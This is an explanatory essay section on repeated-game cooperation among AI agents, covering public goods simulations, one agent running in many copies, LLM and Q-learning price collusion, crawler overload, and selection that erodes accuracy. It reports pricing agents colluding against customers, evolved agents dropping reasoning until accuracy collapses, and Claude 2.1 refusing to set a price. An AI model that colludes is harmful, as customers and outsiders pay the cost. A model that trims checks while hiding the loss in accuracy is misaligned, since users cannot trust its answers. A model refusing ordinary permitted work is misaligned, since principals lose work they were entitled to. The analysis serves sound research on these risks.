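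One player also can't punish a free-rider effectively. If one member of a group of 64 withholds its contribution in response, the free-rider loses 0.03 points, and so does each of the 62 others. The punisher saves 0.97 points, so the others can't tell whether it is punishing someone or free-riding itself. Longer memories can help somewhat. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, find that they make it easier for cooperation to evolve in public goods games, especially in small groups.

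### What happened in groups of up to 256 strategies

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write cooperative or selfish strategies and turn them into code. They collected 9,216 strategies for the public goods game and two others. In the *collective risk* game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute also keep 1. In the *common resource* game, players harvest from a stock that grows back if everyone shows restraint. Even a full stock disappears for good after one round if everyone harvests heavily.

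In the common resource game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 reached just 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In the public goods game, groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies did much worse once the share of cooperative members fell to around 40%. Gemini's selfish strategies did less damage because they were more likely to start by cooperating.

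The harder test was whether users would keep choosing cooperative agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who played in random groups of 4 or 64 and copied higher earners. The table shows the averages at the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations, on the same scale from worst to best.

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Group result | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Group result |
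| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, these results mean that users averaged about 1.65 points a round in groups of four and 1.04 in groups of 64. Copying whoever earned more left users in the larger groups with barely more than if nobody had contributed. The 23% in the collective risk game is also close to what a group of 64 would get if nobody contributed.

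Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some of them happened to contain only cooperative users, who then earned a lot. If 40% of users are cooperative, a cooperative user in a group of four has a 6% chance of having three cooperative partners. In a group of 64, the chance of having 63 cooperative partners is practically zero. In the public goods game, players also lose less by contributing in small groups, because a player in a group of four gets back half of what they contribute.

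The results changed little when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. They depended more on how strongly earnings influenced copying, but larger groups still had a greater risk of bad outcomes.

If the players in these simulations could see who had contributed, they might be able to punish free-riders in their other dealings. Suppose a member of a group of 64 also plays the usual two-player game with another member, who will stop cooperating in that game if the first free-rides in the group. By free-riding and also defecting in the pair, the first member gains 2.97 points in the first round. In each later round, it gains 0.97 in the group but loses 2 in the pair. Contributing is therefore the better choice if δ is at least 0.74, even if the rest of the group never reacts. With two such partners, the threshold falls to 0.62.

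### One policy in many copies

If a firm runs 1,000 copies of one agent, they all share the same weaknesses, whereas 1,000 human buyers would each negotiate somewhat differently. Jung and colleagues found, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner had cheated it than after both had cooperated. A counterpart that noticed this in one match could take advantage of it in every other match.

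Running many copies of an agent also gives counterparts more reason to look for its weaknesses. Suppose finding one costs €50,000 in trial negotiations, and using it earns the counterpart an extra €2,000 per deal. Against a single agent that makes ten deals, the search would lose money. Against 1,000 copies that make ten deals each, it would bring in €20 million. A principal that tests one copy and multiplies the expected loss by 1,000 may therefore underestimate the danger, because counterparts are more likely to search for a weakness they can use against every copy.

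An error can also affect all the copies at once. Suppose a carrier changes the format of its delivery records, and 1,000 tit-for-tat purchasing agents each misread one delivery as late. If their suppliers also play tit-for-tat, all 1,000 partnerships start alternating between cooperation and defection. Until someone intervenes, each principal loses an average of €500 a week, for a total of €500,000 a week. A firm could limit such losses by introducing new versions of the agent gradually, or by requiring a check before many copies retaliate in the same week.

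Copies of an agent that share their records can deter defection where separate agents could not. If a supplier meets each of a firm's 1,000 copies only once and the copies keep separate records, the supplier has no reason to treat any of them well. If the copies share a record, the supplier is in effect dealing with one player for 1,000 rounds. The record has to be accurate, though, because a single false entry could turn all the copies against an honest supplier.

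Copies of an agent that share records also detect dishonesty faster. It can take 1,000 deals to tell whether a counterpart claims more errors than an honest one would make. If 1,000 copies each deal with that counterpart once a week, they complete that many deals in a week.

Once the firm has found a weakness, it can correct every copy at once, although the same correction may not work for every model. Jung and colleagues added a short reminder that the most profitable move in one round may not lead to the highest total. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones before the reminder, and 80 points more after it. Llama-3.1-8B still cooperated slightly more with the extortionate ones.

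When copies act for different principals in the same group, the developer's incentives can differ from those of its users. In the public goods game with k = 2, each contributed point returns 2 points to the group as a whole. A developer whose agents serve more than half of the group therefore raises its users' combined earnings by making every copy contribute. But each user would earn more by switching to an agent that free-rides (0.97 points more per round in a group of 64).

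## Who gains when agents cooperate, their principals or everyone else?

Repeated interaction gives an agent a reason to treat its counterpart well, but no reason to consider outsiders, who can't respond in later rounds. The resulting cooperation can leave outsiders worse off. If two sellers' agents cooperate by keeping prices high, their principals earn more than they would from competing, and their customers pay more.

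### Two agents and an outsider

Suppose the two manufacturers also sell similar machines to the same customers. Each week, each firm's agent either cooperates with the other firm by keeping its price high or undercuts it. The firms' gains are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in thousands of euros. The customers are the outsiders, and the table shows how much worse off they are than if both firms undercut.

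| Prices | First firm | Second firm | Customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both high | 3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| First firm undercuts | 5 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Both undercut | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Compared with competition, high prices leave the firms 4 better off in total and the customers 6 worse off. The difference comes from lost sales to customers who would have paid more than a machine costs to make but less than the high price.

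Suppose each agent also downloads technical data every week from a small website run by volunteers. Downloading slowly costs the agent's firm 1, because the data arrives late, and saves the volunteers and their users 5. It doesn't affect the other manufacturer.

If its counterpart plays grim trigger, the firm earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more by keeping its price high than by undercutting. The firm loses 1 every week by downloading slowly, a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ).

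| δ | Gain from keeping the price high | Gain from downloading slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 196 | −100 |

High prices lose money when δ is low but are very profitable when it is high. Slow downloading loses money at every δ, and the total loss grows as δ rises because later weeks count for more.

In principle, the two agents could enforce restraint on each other by threatening to end the weekly parts swap permanently unless the other downloads slowly. Each firm would then earn 3 − 1 = 2 a week. Its most profitable deviation would be to shade a delivery and download at full speed, which would earn it 5 now and 1 in each later week. The arrangement is stable if δ is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, and it is one of the many outcomes that the folk theorem allows. But even when δ is high enough, neither firm has a reason to propose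 it, because both would earn 3 instead of 2 without the slow-download condition, and only the outsider would lose.

### How punishing price cuts keeps prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level and punish any seller who undercuts the others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market with two sellers, whose products differ slightly and cost 1 per unit to make. Customers buy one of the two products or neither. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same market with larger sales figures, and the numbers below use their scale.

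At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, and each earns 22.29 per period. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 per period from each.

If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one then cuts its price to about 1.66, it attracts many of the other's customers and earns about 41 in that period. If the other seller responds by charging the competitive price from then on, both earn 22.29 in every later period. The cut therefore gains about 7.4 once and loses about 11.5 per period afterwards, so keeping the price high is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also give a threshold of about 40% for grim trigger. Firms that change prices daily and expect to stay in business for years have a δ far above this threshold.

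Under the demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit by about 23 per period. It reduces the customers' surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they pay, by about 39, or about 1.7 for every 1 that the sellers gain.

### Algorithms that learned to collude

Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple software can learn such a scheme without being told to collude. Their sellers used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation, including discounted future profit. It updates the table from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest value. Each program chose from 15 prices, based only on the two prices from the previous period. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

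Once their behaviour had settled, the programs' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program lowered its own price by about 13% in response, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to normal after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it lowered the price-cutter's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

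This punishment is more forgiving than grim trigger, which the programs never learned. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the programs occasionally trying lower prices as experiments while learning, since a partner that never stopped punishing would have locked both into low prices.

Longer horizons helped the sellers, as theory predicts. Profits were about 85% of the way to the monopoly level with δ at 0.95, but only 16% with δ at 0.35, which is below the threshold. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could be due to the limited list of prices. More competition helped customers, but profits were still 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56% with four.

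The main reason to doubt that this would happen in practice was how slowly the programs settled. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices hourly.

### Language models as sellers

Language models remove that obstacle because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each seller's model the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and let it write notes for its next turn. They told each model to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a language model. Each run lasted 300 periods.

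Small changes to the instructions affected prices. GPT-4's profits were close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated the importance of profit, and lower when it included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. Its last column shows how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

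| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompt mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, same but prefers earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, prompt repeats profit goal | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, two years after the main experiment, and found that the problem persisted in a more capable model. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, but its profit was less than halfway to the monopoly profit. Each seller would have earned about 32.5 if both had charged 1.79 throughout, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, periods or runs. Poorly coordinated high prices can therefore hurt customers without earning the sellers the full monopoly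 profit.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that the prospect of retaliation keeps GPT-4's prices up. On average, the agents answered a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. The agents also sometimes warned against starting a price war in their notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences, and let it choose again. The resulting prices were substantially higher.

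Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit barely changed their prices. This adds little evidence that language models ignore δ, because the prompt gave no number. An agent with a δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, but still has good reason to keep prices high. Telling the agent that its firm will probably leave the market next week would be a better test.

The same thing happened in auctions, where the outsider is the seller. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item that both valued at the same amount. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each bidder earned 11.5% of that value on average, compared with 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often. Since one of them always won, the bidders' gains came entirely from the seller, whose revenue fell from about 99% of the item's value to 77%. A seller who noticed this could set a minimum price.

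### When prices stay competitive

Agents do not always collude, and whether they do can depend on details that customers never see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Most ordinary learning programs eventually priced this way. They paired seven of these programs in every possible way, and after 10 million periods prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 markets that did not involve a method called UCB.

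Language models were less predictable. Two of them could keep prices high when they saw the full recent history, including the competitor's prices, and set a new price every period. They moved towards competition when they saw only a summary of their own past profits and periodically set probabilities for a range of prices. This may be partly because an agent that can't see a competitor's price cut, or can't respond quickly, will find it hard to punish. In some markets that mixed the two setups, one model kept returning to a high price and the other charged slightly less, with both prices above cost.

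Differences between the sellers can also help customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when the agents have different discount factors, because the less patient agent has more to gain from a price cut. In the market described earlier, monopoly pricing under grim trigger breaks down if just one seller has a discount factor below 0.39.

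High prices can also arise without collusion. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, two UCB programs kept prices near the maximum even though each learned only from its own profit. Calvano and colleagues stress the difference between collusion and charging too much because a program has failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. A firm would probably replace a program that made this mistake, but it has no financial reason to replace one that colludes successfully.

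Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite evidence that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better pricing can raise margins without any help from a competitor, so the faster growth doesn't show that the firms' software colluded.

### Restraint that only outsiders notice

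Shared internet resources provide examples of the opposite problem, in which considerate behavior costs the principal money. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages, have taken some small code-hosting sites offline. The crawlers were competing to collect training data for language models, and their combined traffic had the same effect as a deliberate attack.

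Part of this is a dilemma among the crawlers' operators, because none of them can download from a site that is offline. But an operator that has already copied the code loses little if the site then fails. One that returns every day for updates has a reason to keep the site running, though not to leave enough capacity for the programmers who use it. Slow pages hurt those programmers and the people who maintain the site, but neither group is a player in the operators' game.

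A site can change this if it can recognise a crawler and block it. Suppose access is worth 4 a week to the operator if its crawler downloads at full speed and 3 if it downloads slowly. If the site blocks fast crawlers from the following week, downloading at full speed gives the operator 4 once and nothing afterwards. Downloading slowly is then at least as good for the operator if δ is at least (4 − 3)/4 = 1/4. The site is now a player in the repeated game instead of an outsider, and it benefits from the repetition. This protection fails if the crawler can easily return under another name.

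### What happens to traits nobody pays for

Selection can remove restraint that nobody rewards, even if no firm objects to it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows how this can happen, using accuracy instead of restraint. Each run started with 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their instructions, and the agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a model created its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

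In one market, agents received 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round, so its starting balance of 1,000 ran out in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer. As average use fell to 160 tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right. Some of the later instructions were to show no reasoning.

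A second market charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Accuracy there rose to 94%. In a third version, which replaced agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, though that change could be due to chance. Accuracy therefore collapsed in the first market because accurate answers required tokens, which that market charged for, and not because accuracy went unrewarded.

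Considerate conduct often raises running costs similarly. An agent may need extra tokens to check whether a website is struggling or whether a deal harms a third party, and a firm that selects agents by their running costs could remove these checks without intending to. The experiment didn't test this, and it used only one model and one kind of task. Real customers would also notice if 90% of their answers were wrong, and would go elsewhere. Outsiders aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere, so the market is less likely to correct agents that become less considerate towards them.

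### Could cooperation among AI systems leave people out?

Dan Hendrycks raises a broader version of this worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Reciprocity benefits those who can repay a favour, and people may have little to offer much more capable AI systems. Such systems could do better by cooperating with each other and leaving people out.

More frequent interaction could by itself lead agents to favor other agents over people. With the interest rate and break-up risk used earlier, the break-even share is about 40% for a person an agent deals with once a year, and practically zero for another agent it deals with every hour. An agent that cared only about payoffs could therefore be right to trust almost any unfamiliar software agent while treating many people as one-off customers.

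One reply is that people still decide which AI systems survive. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares these systems to domesticated animals in the title of a 2026 article, *Domesticated, not feral*. The arithmetic markets fit this comparison, since a different payment rule raised final accuracy from 10% to 94%. But human selection mainly protects the people who do the selecting. Just as a guard dog's owner may be happy with an animal that the neighbours fear, a firm may be happy with a pricing agent that overcharges its customers.

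The law can also protect outsiders by making it expensive to harm them, whatever the value of δ. In the three-party example, each firm earns 2 a week more from high prices than from competition. If an authority has a 1% chance each week of catching the firms, a fine of 200 (€200,000) each would cancel the expected gain. An offence is hard to prove, however, because competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out, and pricing agents can collude without communicating. The firms may not know that their agents are colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no.

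Officials have started to reject ignorance as an excuse. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He meant that a company needs to understand how its pricing technology works, which is a narrower standard than banning software that learns on its own to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues add that auditors would have to examine how a firm deploys its model, as well as the model and its prompt. Ng and Shen describe a more automatic approach by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which one program monitors a simulated market for collusion and another imposes increasing penalties.

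Customers could also use their own agents. Suppose the two manufacturers have a weekly δ of 0.9, well above the threshold of 1/2 for keeping prices high. If the customers' agents combine seven weeks of purchases into a single order, the gain from undercutting is seven times as large and the other firm can't retaliate for seven weeks. The discount factor between orders is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so undercutting becomes more profitable than keeping prices high, and prices fall. With a weekly δ of 0.991, though, customers would have to combine about 77 weeks of purchases, which few could do.

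Shopping agents can also create a new vulnerability for consumers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents. Consumers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement. A customer with a poor agent may therefore be easier to exploit than one who shops in person.

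Repeat business protects customers better against bad quality than against high prices. Suppose two firms make the same kind of machine. A customer who gets a faulty one can buy from the other firm next time, so each firm has a reason to maintain quality. But if both charge the same high price, switching doesn't help. The customer needs a third seller or must be willing to go without the machine.

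### Conduct that needs another source

Repeated interaction supports considerate conduct when the person who benefits from it can notice inconsiderate treatment and respond in a way that hurts the principal enough to deter it. The table applies this test to the examples above.

| Conduct | Who can respond | What can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending parts of the agreed grade | The counterpart | Repetition |
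| Downloading slowly from a site that can block the agent | The site | Repetition |
| Downloading slowly from a site that can't | Nobody | Law, or the agent's own goals |
| Setting competitive prices | The other seller, who punishes low prices | Law, large orders, or the agent's own goals |
| Giving accurate answers that nobody checks | Nobody | Paid checks, or the agent's own goals |

An agent's own goals can include the welfare of others. According to Ng and Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that when contracts can't cover every situation, no set of rules can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best result for the group. Agents that also give weight to the group's welfare can close it. Huang and colleagues created such agents by adding an instruction to the prompt.

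The three-party example shows how much weight would be enough. Let λ be the value that an agent places on one point for an outsider, compared with one point for its own principal. Downloading slowly costs the principal 1 and saves outsiders 5, so the agent does it if λ is at least 1/5. With high prices, the agent values mutual cooperation at 3 − 6λ and undercutting alone at 5 − 4λ, while mutual undercutting is still worth 1. Against grim trigger, it keeps its price high only if

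δ ≥ (2 + 2λ)/(4 − 4λ).

At λ = 1/4, the agent downloads slowly but still colludes if δ is at least 0.83. If λ is 1/3 or more, it competes regardless of δ.

Training can also make a model reluctant to harm outsiders, but that reluctance may be crude. When Fish and colleagues tested models as the only seller in a market, two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused to set a price. In one refusal, it said its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. Even a principal with no wish to exploit anyone would probably replace such an agent quickly.

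Selection affects the two kinds of restraint differently. An agent that undercuts out of concern for customers costs its principal the profits of collusion, but it never earns less than the competitor in the same market. An agent that downloads slowly leaves its principal 1 point a week behind a competitor that doesn't, so it is more likely to disappear if firms copy whoever earns more. A rule that required both firms to download slowly would remove this disadvantage, because each would lose the same amount.
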